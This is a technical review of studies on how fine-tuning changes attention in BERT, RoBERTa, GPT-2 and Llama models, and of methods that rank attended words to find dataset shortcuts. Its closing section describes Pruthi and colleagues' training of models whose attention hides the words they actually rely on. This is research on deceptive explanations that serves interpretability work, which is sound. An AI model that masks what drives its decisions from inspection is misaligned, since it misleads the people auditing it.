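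The lower layers agree largely because they hardly moved, though Hao and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that BERT learned transferable language knowledge there during pre-training. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so if two rows are each within 0.01 nats of the same starting point, the divergence between them is at most (0.1 + 0.1)², or 0.04 nats. The differences in the last layers are more informative. They are consistent with those layers adapting to the dataset, but we cannot tell from them whether the layers learned the task or the dataset's artefacts.

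### Negation and the control task

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, predicted a particular change in attention and tested for it, whereas a divergence measures any change. They studied negation scope, the part of a sentence that a negation word (the cue) affects. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", the cue is "not", and everything except "and" is in its scope. They hypothesised that in some heads, words in the scope attend mostly to the cue and words outside the scope attend mostly to something else.

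This turns every head into a classifier that needs no training. It classifies a token as in scope if the token's largest attention weight is on the cue. For the F1 score, precision is the share of tokens classified as in scope that actually are, and recall is the share of in-scope tokens that it classifies correctly.

Zhao and Bethard began with pre-trained models and a corpus of Sherlock Holmes stories with marked negation scopes. The average head in the smaller BERT had an F1 of only 9.0 out of 100, but head 4 in layer 8 reached 53.8. A head that always attended to the same nearby position, such as the preceding or following word, would score at most 20.4. Putting every word in scope would score 50.7, only slightly below the best head, and no head in the other three models they tested reached that score. Zhao and Bethard consider this rule unrealistic because a head would need information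 about the negation cue's location to follow it.

The best of 144 heads could also look good by luck, or because it favours nearby words. A regression showed that scope explained far more of this head's attention to the cue than distance did. Zhao and Bethard also tested all the heads on another corpus, of film, book and product reviews with different rules for marking scope, and the same head came first. Kendall's τ between the two full rankings was 0.415. This is the share of head pairs ranked in the same order on both corpora minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so about 71% of pairs kept their order.

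They then fine-tuned each model on 662 negation examples from the Holmes stories to label every token as in or out of scope, with braces marking the cue. A control task had the same kind of input and output, but gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, arbitrary label of "in" or "out", in about the same proportions as the real labels. A model can master this task only by memorising each word's label, so knowledge of negation does not help.

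The control is needed because fifty passes through a few hundred Holmes sentences change the attention weights whatever the labels mean, and some heads will attend more to "not" as a side effect. If the control task raises a head's negation score as much as the negation task does, there is no reason to attribute the increase to what the model learned about negation.

Zhao and Bethard trained ten models per task. The smaller BERT learned both tasks well, with an F1 of 92.8 on negation and 95.9% accuracy on the control task for words it had seen. The average F1 of the individual heads, still used as untrained classifiers, changed as follows:

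| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the control task | After the negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| BERT, larger | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

Only the two smaller models support the hypothesis. All four improved significantly on their pre-trained versions, so without the control in the third column they would all seem to have learned to attend to negation cues. But the larger BERT improved just as much by memorising arbitrary labels. The larger RoBERTa did better after the negation task than after the control, but its runs varied too much for the difference to be significant. Both larger models were at least as good as the smaller ones at finding negation scope, so they presumably represent it in some other way.

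In the smaller BERT, the best head's score rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after the negation task and stayed at about 53 after the control. Most of the improvement came in layers 6 to 10, although the overall change was largest in the last layers. Heads that had been good at negation did not improve more than the rest. Looking only at the heads that stood out in the pre-trained model would therefore miss much of what fine-tuning does.

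The review corpus again served to check whether the models had merely fitted the Holmes stories, in which case different heads might have improved on each corpus. In the smaller BERT, τ rose to 0.516 after the negation task and stayed at 0.409 after the control task. The smaller RoBERTa showed a similar pattern. In the larger BERT, τ fell to almost zero after the control task, although the average score rose.

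Zhao and Bethard carefully measured where the models attend, but they did not disable any heads to see whether the predictions depend on them. Their control task, memorising a word list, also requires no context, so some of the gain over the control could come from having to relate words at all rather than from negation itself. They suggest trying several control tasks that vary in how closely they relate to the phenomenon being studied.

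A closer control for a suspected artefact would be to fine-tune one model on MNLI and another on a version in which "never" is equally common under all three labels. If attention to "never" rises only in the first model, the word's uneven distribution across labels is the likely cause.

### A summariser whose diagonal grows

Early examples with generative models had no such controls. In *Automatic Text Summarization of COVID-19 Medical Research Articles using BERT and GPT-2*, Tan, Kieuvongngam and Niu (2020) fine-tuned a compressed GPT-2 with six layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Each training text contained keywords, a marker and then the abstract of a medical article, so the model had to learn to write the abstract from the keywords.

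Tan and colleagues ran one such text through the model before and after fine-tuning and displayed four attention heads. A plain diagonal in one head and vertical stripes in another appeared both times, so we can't learn anything about the new data from them. In the other two heads, a diagonal shifted to the left was stronger after fine-tuning, and stronger after five epochs (passes through the training data) than after one. Here, a shifted diagonal means that successive words of the summary attend to successive keywords.

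Tan and colleagues concluded that their training strategy worked as expected. The pattern makes sense for this task, because the keywords in their example follow the order of the abstract. But they chose the four heads from 72 because those heads looked interesting, and they used a single text. Pre-trained models also have heads that attend to earlier copies of a word, and such a head would produce a shifted diagonal whenever a summary repeats its keywords in order. Training on keywords paired with the wrong abstracts would have been a useful control. The stronger diagonal also did not bring clearly better summaries, since the overlap with the human-written abstracts hardly differed between one and five epochs.

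A change in attention can also reverse. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) tracks attention in a model as it is trained with LoRA to represent the meaning of a sentence as a vector. After 100 steps, attention in "a man is driving a car" had moved from the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". After 20,000 steps, attention was spread more evenly again, and performance had declined. Comparing only the first and last versions of the model would have missed the shift.

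### Larger models, full fine-tuning and LoRA

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend these comparisons to generative models with up to seven billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, question answering and translation. They used KL divergence to measure how much each head differed from its pre-trained version. Unlike in BERT, the change was not concentrated in one region of the network, and its distribution varied with the model and the task.

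They also estimated which components carry the information the task needs, by masking that information in the input and tracing the effect on the output. The important components sat in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention had changed most. A large change in attention is therefore a poor guide to what matters for the prediction.

The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. Li, Sen and colleagues report average divergences of about 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B, and they infer that larger models need to change less. But an average of 7 nats means that attention weights shrank by a geometric mean factor of about 1,100, which would be drastic for two or three epochs. A bounded measure such as Jensen–Shannon divergence would help show whether a few near-zero weights inflate the average.

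For LoRA, the most detailed comparison comes from Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*. They studied RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B that scores how relevant a document is to a search query. Its attention sink is always the first token, so they left that token out and computed, for each head, the share of the remaining attention that falls on a set F of token pairs:

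$$N_F=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in F}a_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_{j>0}a_{ij}}$$

$a_{ij}$ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the numbering starts at 0. Across 1,000 pairs of a query and a relevant document, LoRA training raised the attention from document words to query words in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later layers. Attention between identical words generally fell from layer 11 onwards, which is surprising for a model that matches documents to queries.

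Perlman and colleagues then restored the original attention matrices in parts of the network. When they kept LoRA's attention updates in only six neighbouring layers between 10 and 18, the model recovered more than half of the improvement in ranking. That figure includes the effect of the feed-forward updates, which stayed in place throughout. The six layers overlap with those where attention to query words and rare words rose, but Perlman and colleagues describe the link as correlational.

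Direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning are scarce. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, trained the smallest GPT-2 both ways to summarise news articles. Full fine-tuning changed attention most in layer 2, with a KL divergence of 0.024 from the original model. LoRA changed attention less overall, but its changes in layers 3 and 5 were substantial. Mishra also reports single heads with divergences of up to 0.85 in layers 6 and 10. One such head among 12 would raise its layer's average to at least 0.07, well above layer 2's 0.024, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent. The paper is also unclear about whether layers 2, 3 and 5 or layers 5 to 8 changed most. How the two methods differ in their effect on attention is still an open question, especially for larger models.

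The most relevant comparison for finding faults in data is between a model fine-tuned on clean data and one fine-tuned on faulty data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) makes this comparison with GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. When 40% of the sentiment labels in the training data were wrong, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, but its attention differed only slightly from that of the model trained on correct labels. The differences were also small for the other models, tasks and types of error, though wrong labels generally changed attention more than typing or grammar errors did.

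Sinks may account for some of this stability, because the study averages over all tokens without removing them. Chance also affects the results, since Llama-2's accuracy with 40% wrong labels was 96%, 84% or 27% depending on the seed. The study compares the representations of clean runs with different seeds, but not their attention. Random label errors are also not artefacts, since no word predicts them. Even so, a fault that reduced Qwen2's accuracy by more than a third barely changed its average attention, so a small divergence does not guarantee that the training data are sound.

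## How are attention weights summed over a dataset to find suspect words?

Averaging attention over all tokens, as the study of wrong labels did, can hide a large change in one word, so researchers who look for artefacts add up the attention for each word separately. They run the fine-tuned model on every example, take one row of each attention map (usually the [CLS] row of the last layer) and add each weight to a running total for the word that receives it. They then rank the words by total or average weight. This avoids hand-picking examples, and a word that received high attention by chance in one example will usually rank lower once the others are included.

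Summed attention weights cannot separate shortcuts from words that are relevant to the label. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lukewarm film review that a classifier labels favourable because the review mentions Spielberg. Such a classifier may attend strongly to both "Spielberg" and "great", but only "great" expresses an opinion. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the attention maps, which Wang and colleagues get from a second dataset and lists of synonyms.

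### Ranking, comparing and replacing words

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, the film-review dataset, and averaged the last layer's [CLS] row over the heads. They multiplied each weight by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label was "unfavourable", then averaged the results for each word. Dividing by the sum over the vocabulary gives $I_t$, and the final score includes a penalty for rare words:

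$$\hat I_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of times word t occurs. The penalty is included because a rare word can get a high average by chance. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.72λ for a word that occurs three times and 0.14λ for one that occurs 1,000 times. This favours the more common word by a factor of 10 when λ is 4 and about 320 when λ is 10. Wang and colleagues consider the method fairly insensitive to λ, but 22 of the top 50 words differ between these two settings.

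The formula also doesn't work for a word that occurs mostly in reviews classified as unfavourable, because the word's average is negative and a negative number has no logarithm. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handle such words. All the opinion words they show at the top of the film and restaurant lists are favourable, such as "terrific" and "irresistible".

In the second step, they run the same model on another dataset for the same task, such as restaurant reviews from Yelp. They rescale both lists of scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the second from the first. For example, "Spielberg" might score 0.9 on film reviews and 0.1 on restaurant reviews, while "great" scores 0.95 and 0.93. The differences are 0.8 and 0.02, so "Spielberg" stays on the list of suspects and "great" is removed. But "ambitious" also stays because it is rare in restaurant reviews, even though it is real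 praise for a film.

The third step is meant to remove words like "ambitious". Wang and colleagues replace each suspect word with synonyms in every text that contains it and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. A synonym should work about as well if the word matters for its meaning, but accuracy should change if the word only happens to occur with a label, because its synonyms probably don't. In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from unfavourable to favourable.

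Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment supports part of this reasoning. They had a language model edit opinion words out of film reviews without changing the overall sentiment. These words are strongly associated with the labels, but removing them changed BERT's predicted probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

The replacement step is a kind of counterfactual edit, so unlike the attention ranking, it tests whether the prediction depends on the word. It can still wrongly flag a word when the replacement produces odd English, such as "Keep loaf I made fresh", because the model may react to the phrasing. It can also miss a shortcut whose synonyms are artefacts too. In MNLI, "no", "never" and "nothing" all indicate contradiction, so swapping one for another might leave the predictions unchanged, and the method would then miss all three.

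### What human judges made of the lists

No complete list of the shortcuts in these datasets exists, so Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers. Three of them saw each word in several sentences and answered whether it determines the sentiment. A word that doesn't counted as a true shortcut. These are the numbers of such words among the top 50:

| Dataset | After ranking by attention | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
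|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| Amazon (kitchen products) | 39 | 50 | 50 |

Attention alone is nearly useless for the film dataset, where it mostly picks out words of praise. Even after all three steps, about two thirds of the words flagged in that dataset are false alarms. The workers agreed fairly well (an intraclass correlation of 0.72), so careless answers probably don't explain the differences between datasets.

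The perfect score for kitchen products is less informative than it seems, because the workers judged whether a word expresses sentiment, and most English words don't. Fifty words drawn at random from kitchen reviews would probably score well too, but Wang and colleagues report no such baseline. Their list for this dataset includes "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex", which obviously don't express sentiment. The workers' answers don't show whether the model treats these words as if they did, though the synonym step gives some evidence on this.

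A test with known artefacts is more informative. Wang and colleagues used a set of biographies in which the task is to tell surgeons from other physicians. Its creators had kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender would predict the occupation. Of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", six were among the method's top ten and nine among its top 50. The other four in the top ten were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". This is a good result, but the artefact was strong and consisted of common single words, which is the easiest case for a word list.

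The comparison step also assumes that the second dataset lacks the artefact. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when the artefacts come from a shared way of collecting data. MNLI's second test set, for example, has much the same artefacts as the first. "Never" would rank high on both sets, so the difference would be close to zero and the method would class the word as a genuine clue.

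If the datasets differ a lot, the comparison picks out words typical of the first dataset's subject, whether or not they predict a label. For example, restaurant reviews hardly ever mention Spielberg, so the penalty for rare words is enough to lower the name's score there. This may be why the kitchen list is full of words for kitchenware.

### Attention in place of word counts

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, avoid the need for a second dataset by comparing the model with a simulated human reader. They start from local mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly a word goes with a label, and replace the word counts with attention. The attention mass of a word is the total weight that [CLS] gives it in the last layer, over the whole training set. For a word t and a label y, the score is

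$$\mathrm{ALMI}(t,y)=p(t,y)\cdot\log\frac{p(y\mid t)}{p(y)}$$

where p(t,y) is the share of all attention mass that falls on t in examples labelled y, p(y|t) is the share of t's own mass that comes from those examples, and p(y) is the share of all mass that belongs to label y.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Each [CLS] row sums to 1, so the total mass is 1,000 if every token counts. Contradiction examples have 330 of it. "Not" receives 50, of which 40 is in contradiction examples. Then p(t,y) is 0.04, p(y|t) is 0.8 and p(y) is 0.33, and with natural logarithms

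$$\mathrm{ALMI}=0.04\times\ln\frac{0.8}{0.33}=0.04\times 0.886\approx 0.035$$

If the model gave "not" a tenth of this attention, in the same proportions, the score would drop to 0.0035. If the word's mass were spread over the labels in the same way as everything else, the logarithm and the score would both be zero. A word therefore gets a high ALMI only if it is associated with a label in the data and the model attends to it. But y is the correct label, and the formula does not include the model's prediction.

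Attention sinks can also score high. Suppose full stops receive 300 of the 1,000, with 126 of that in contradiction examples. Contradiction's share is then 42%, not much above the base rate of 33%, but full stops receive so much attention overall that their score is still 0.126 × ln(0.42/0.33), or about 0.030, nearly as high as that of "not". In Ren and Xiong's results for MNLI, the full stop ranks third for contradiction, after "no" and "not".

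### Comparing the model with a simulated reader

The human side of the comparison comes from E-Z Reader, a computer model of eye movements that estimates how long a person looks at each word. Ren and Xiong compute the same score with these reading times in place of attention weights and rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1. The shortcut degree of a word is then

$$\frac{I_{\text{model}}-I_{\text{human}}}{I_{\text{model}}}$$

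A word that scores 0.9 for the model and 0.3 for human reading has a shortcut degree of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. Ren and Xiong reason that people rarely rely on shortcut words to understand a text, so a word that scores much higher for the model than for human reading is suspect.

The differences they found are far smaller than in this example. These are the top words for contradiction in MNLI, with the shortcut degree worked out from the rounded scores:

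| Word | Model's attention | Simulated reading | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| not | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| full stop | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| never | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The two lists have almost the same order, and the human scores are lower by a nearly constant margin of a few per cent. Differences in the third decimal place can therefore decide which word ranks first as a shortcut. The full stop ranks first in Ren and Xiong's final list. They see this as an improvement because words with little meaning move up, but they don't test whether removing a full stop changes any prediction, which would be easy to do.

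Ren and Xiong conclude from the similar lists that words which matter to the model also matter for human comprehension. A simpler explanation is that both scores use the same labels. "Not" occurs mostly in contradiction examples, so it will be associated with contradiction whether we weight its occurrences by attention or by reading time. E-Z Reader also has no information about the task, and would give "not" the same reading time if the task were to spot spelling mistakes. Eberle, Brandl and colleagues (2022) call E-Z Reader's reading times task-neutral in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*

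People read differently depending on their task. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) compared people's reading times on a question-driven task with transformers' attention weights, and found that the reading times resembled the weights of models trained for the same task. A person looking for contradictions has good reason to read "not" carefully, since it can reverse a sentence's meaning. But the word is valid evidence in some pairs and an accidental clue in others, and human reading times can't be used to distinguish the two uses.

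### Does training with the list help?

Ren and Xiong tested their list by masking the 5% of words with the highest shortcut degree in the training data and fine-tuning BERT again. They did the same with lists from simpler methods. The table gives the accuracy on HANS and on part of PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words. This part contains only pairs with different meanings, so a model that relies on word overlap gets them wrong.

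| How the masked words were chosen | HANS | PAWS, different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 61.5% | 23.2% |
| Word counts only | 62.7% | 35.7% |
| Attention only | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| ALMI | 64.5% | 37.8% |
| Same score with reading times | 64.0% | 37.2% |
| Shortcut degree | 65.1% | 40.7% |

The shortcut degree does best, but word counts, which need no attention maps, give most of the improvement on PAWS. Masking a random 5% of words would show how much of the rest comes from choosing the right ones, but Ren and Xiong don't report that control.

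The full HuaSLIM method keeps the words and changes the training instead. A teacher model learns the task in the ordinary way, then a student model of the same design learns from a mixture of the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. For each example, HuaSLIM adds up the shortcut degrees of its suspect words, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to get β. It divides the teacher's scores by T + β before the softmax, where T is a constant called the temperature. If T is 1 and the teacher's scores for three labels are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 without suspect words, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 when β is 1. The student learns to be less confident about examples with many suspect words. An extra attention layer on top of the model also learns to match the simulated reading times.

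With BERT, this raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.1% and on the difficult part of PAWS from 23.2% to 52.7%. On two versions of a fact-checking test whose clue words are balanced across the labels, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 61.7% and from 63.1% to 66.4%. RoBERTa improved by similar amounts, from 68.3% to 75.5% on HANS and from 30.5% to 56.1% on PAWS. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, an advantage over several other methods Ren and Xiong tried.

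It is less clear that the improvement comes from finding shortcuts. HANS and PAWS test for word overlap, but the top words on the contradiction list are negations and punctuation. The full stop has the highest shortcut degree there, so β is above zero for a large share of the examples. The student may benefit from a less confident teacher instead. Without the adjustment for β, BERT scored 64.2% on HANS, so the higher temperature does matter. But Ren and Xiong don't make the comparison needed here, with a constant temperature that is equally high on average. When they used the ALMI scores directly, without the simulated reader, HANS accuracy was 66.3%.

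They also report single scores, without the spread across random seeds. That matters on HANS, where even the baseline varies. Ordinary BERT scored about 52% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, nine points lower than in Ren and Xiong's. The gains on PAWS are too large for such variation to explain easily.

### Artefacts that no word list contains

Ren and Xiong acknowledge that their method finds only individual words and misses artefacts such as overlap and position. More data would not help. For example, the word "judge" can occur in both sentences of an entailment pair and so contribute to their overlap, but if it is just as common under the other two labels, its ALMI is zero. The same applies to every other overlapping word.

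This omission is serious because some of the strongest shortcuts are of this kind. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited MNLI pairs so that the sentences shared at most two words, BERT's probability for entailment fell by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points. Both figures are upper limits. Someone using a list of suspect words would have found the negation effect but missed the larger one.

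A measure of attention between pairs of tokens could in principle detect overlap. Perlman and colleagues, for instance, computed the share of attention that falls on identical words. But someone has to define the set of pairs first, so the method no longer finds artefacts that nobody suspected.

Summing attention weights by word also misses artefacts of length. In MNLI, a hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as its premise tends to be labelled neutral. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits to such pairs lowered BERT's probability for "neutral" by 11 points.

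Text length can also distort a word list, even though the list doesn't show it. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) rank words by attention entropy instead of attention received. They run a fine-tuned hate-speech classifier on its training data and average the entropy of each word's row of attention weights. The suspects are the words with the lowest averages, which draw on the narrowest context. For a dataset on misogyny, the top ten are mostly insults, which are often legitimate evidence of hate speech, but they also include "girls" and "trying".

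However, Attanasio and colleagues average the weights over the heads and apply a second softmax before computing the entropy. The averages lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72, and the resulting distribution is almost uniform however the attention is spread. If all of a token's attention goes to one of 20 tokens, the entropy is 2.95 nats, against a maximum of 3.00. Even attention over 19 tokens gives 2.94. If the method is applied as written, shortening the text by one token therefore lowers the entropy more than concentrating all the attention does, and a word near the top of the list may just be common in short tweets.

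Attanasio and colleagues warn against treating their list as complete, and one of their experiments shows that omitting words can make a correction less effective. They tried an existing method that makes a classifier rely less on 24 listed identity terms, then removed "woman" and "women" from the list. On sentences that mention such terms, the chance that the classifier ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one fell from 78% to 69%, compared with 71% without any correction.

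Automatic word statistics also leave gaps like this. In a dataset of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to toxicity were all insults, and none named any of the eight groups that the dataset's annotators had marked, such as Muslims or women. When a language model proposed patterns that could combine several words, six of the eight groups appeared in those patterns.

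Some clues are spread across many words, none of which looks suspicious alone. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, an anonymous conference submission, studies book reviews in which female reviewers were more often favourable. The reviewers rarely mention their gender, but their choice of topics hints at it. The study fine-tunes one BERT to predict sentiment and another to predict gender, then measures the overlap between the two models' most-attended tokens (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Averaged over sets of different sizes, the overlap was 0.775, compared with about 0.39 for random choices. In one review by a woman, the shared words included "story", "style" and "dementia".

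Some of that overlap would exist without any bias, because both models come from the same BERT and probably have the same attention sinks. Training a third model on arbitrary labels, as in Zhao and Bethard's control task, would show how much.

All these results come from BERT-size classifiers, including those for HuaSLIM, although its full title refers to large language models. Nobody seems to have tested Wang and colleagues' or Ren and Xiong's rankings on a larger generative model. The closest recent work is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), which used actors' names in film reviews as artificial shortcuts. It found attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Its detection method traces what such heads contribute to the decision back to the input words, so it doesn't rely on the size of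 the attention weights alone. The paper reports that the method detects shortcuts in large language models, but the shortcuts it tested were names, which a word list can also contain.

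## Does a word that receives attention affect the prediction?

A word can receive most of a head's attention and barely change the prediction, or receive almost none and decide it. This is because the prediction also depends on the vector that the attention weight multiplies and on everything the model does afterwards. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how useful the weights still are for explaining predictions. Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, so their results don't automatically apply to BERT or to current generative models.

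### Weight and contribution

An attention head multiplies each word's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so a word's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1.5 contributes 0.30. The first word looks three times as important on an attention map but contributes only a fifth as much.

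Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole product:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The matrix $W^V$ and the constant $b^V$ turn j's vector into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps the result back to the size of the model's token vectors.

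They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the smaller BERT without fine-tuning it. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas had very large weights but generally contributed little. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. An ordinary word with three times the weight of another in the same head therefore usually contributes more. This doesn't always hold, because in one head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

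Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, although their weights were not noticeably smaller. Ren and Xiong ranked their list of shortcuts by weight alone, so the full stop may not deserve its place at the top. But fine-tuning changes the value matrices, so a full stop that predicts a label might get a longer vector in their classifier.

Length is still an incomplete measure because it leaves out direction. Two contributions of length 0.30 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector has no effect on the label if the classifier doesn't use its direction.

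### The argument over recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. Most of the models in this dispute read the text in both directions, then used a single attention layer to compute a weighted average of the summaries at all positions. That leaves one row of weights to inspect, but each weight applies to a summary that already contains information about other words.

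Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such models on eight classification and two question-answering datasets, and concluded that attention is not explanation. They found that the attention weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute the conclusion but find this part of the evidence convincing.

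Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave almost the same prediction. They found such weights for many inputs, and argued from this that the original weights cannot be the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace searched for them separately for each text, and an average film review in their IMDb dataset has 179 weights that together determine one number. With so many weights, more than one set probably gives the same number. In a review with the words "brilliant and moving performances", for example, shifting weight from "brilliant" to "moving" may change nothing, because both words favour the same label.

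They therefore trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention different:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\|\alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the summed absolute difference between the two models' label probabilities. The letters a and b stand for the new and the original model, and λ sets how much a difference in attention counts. On IMDb, the new model's probabilities differed from the original's by 1.4 percentage points on average, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.405 nats, more than half the maximum of 0.69. The new model's F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. So a real model can have very different attention and nearly the same predictions, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found by searching text by text.

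Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the weights pick out useful words. They gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
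| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped on every dataset, and the imitator's weights were much worse on all but one. Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on informative words. But this test does not show that the recurrent network's own predictions depended on those words. Artefacts are informative too, so a network that attended to them would also do well on this test, as long as the test data contained them.

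They also forced all attention weights to be equal, which lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. An attention map can explain little if the model barely needs attention. In another check, they trained eight models with different random seeds. The weights varied a lot between seeds on diabetes records with a negative label, so an alternative set of weights is less remarkable for those records.

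The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". A plausible explanation convinces a reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can provide one of several possible explanations, which may be enough for plausibility. Someone looking for shortcuts needs a faithful explanation, because a model that uses a shortcut may also attend to words that make its answer look reasonable.

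### What happens when the highest weight is removed?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Their models, none of which was a transformer, sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Some used recurrent networks, some combined each word only with its neighbours, and some had no processing before the attention layer.

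In the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for only 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. This is partly because documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences. Removing the top sentence still changed the decision more often than removing a random one, so the weights gave some indication of which sentences affected the prediction.

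They also removed items in order of attention, highest first, until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, few removals should be enough. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients, which measure how much the model's confidence in its decision changes with each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models that process words in context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half the documents. In the models that process each word alone, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

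That contrast suggests that much of the trouble comes from context. When each summary contains information about the whole text, removing the summary at "football" does not remove the word from the model's input. The experiment tests whether attention ranks the summaries correctly, which is easier than ranking the original words correctly. It also counts only changed decisions, so it misses a word that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 60%.

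### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, included BERT in their tests. They chose words that a model needed for high accuracy, then added a penalty for attending to them:

$$R=-\lambda\log(1-m)$$

Here m is the total attention on the forbidden words. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 4.6λ when they receive 99% of the attention and 0.01λ when they receive 1%. For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention from [CLS] to these words, either averaged over the heads or, in case someone checks every head, in the head that attended to them most.

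One task used the surgeon and physician biographies on which Wang and colleagues' word list had found gendered words. The others were to identify a person's gender from a biography, to classify a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence, and to predict university admission from a reference letter. These are the results for BERT with the stricter penalty, at λ = 0.1:

| Task and forbidden words | Accuracy without these words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | Their attention, ordinary training | Their attention with penalty |
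|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation: gendered words | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| Gender: pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment: the whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 96.2% | under 0.01% |
| Admission: rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 28.9% | 0.6% |

The sentiment task is the clearest case. Without the review, only the irrelevant sentence remains and no model can do better than guessing. The penalised model's 90.7% accuracy therefore shows that it still uses the review, although its attention maps would suggest otherwise.

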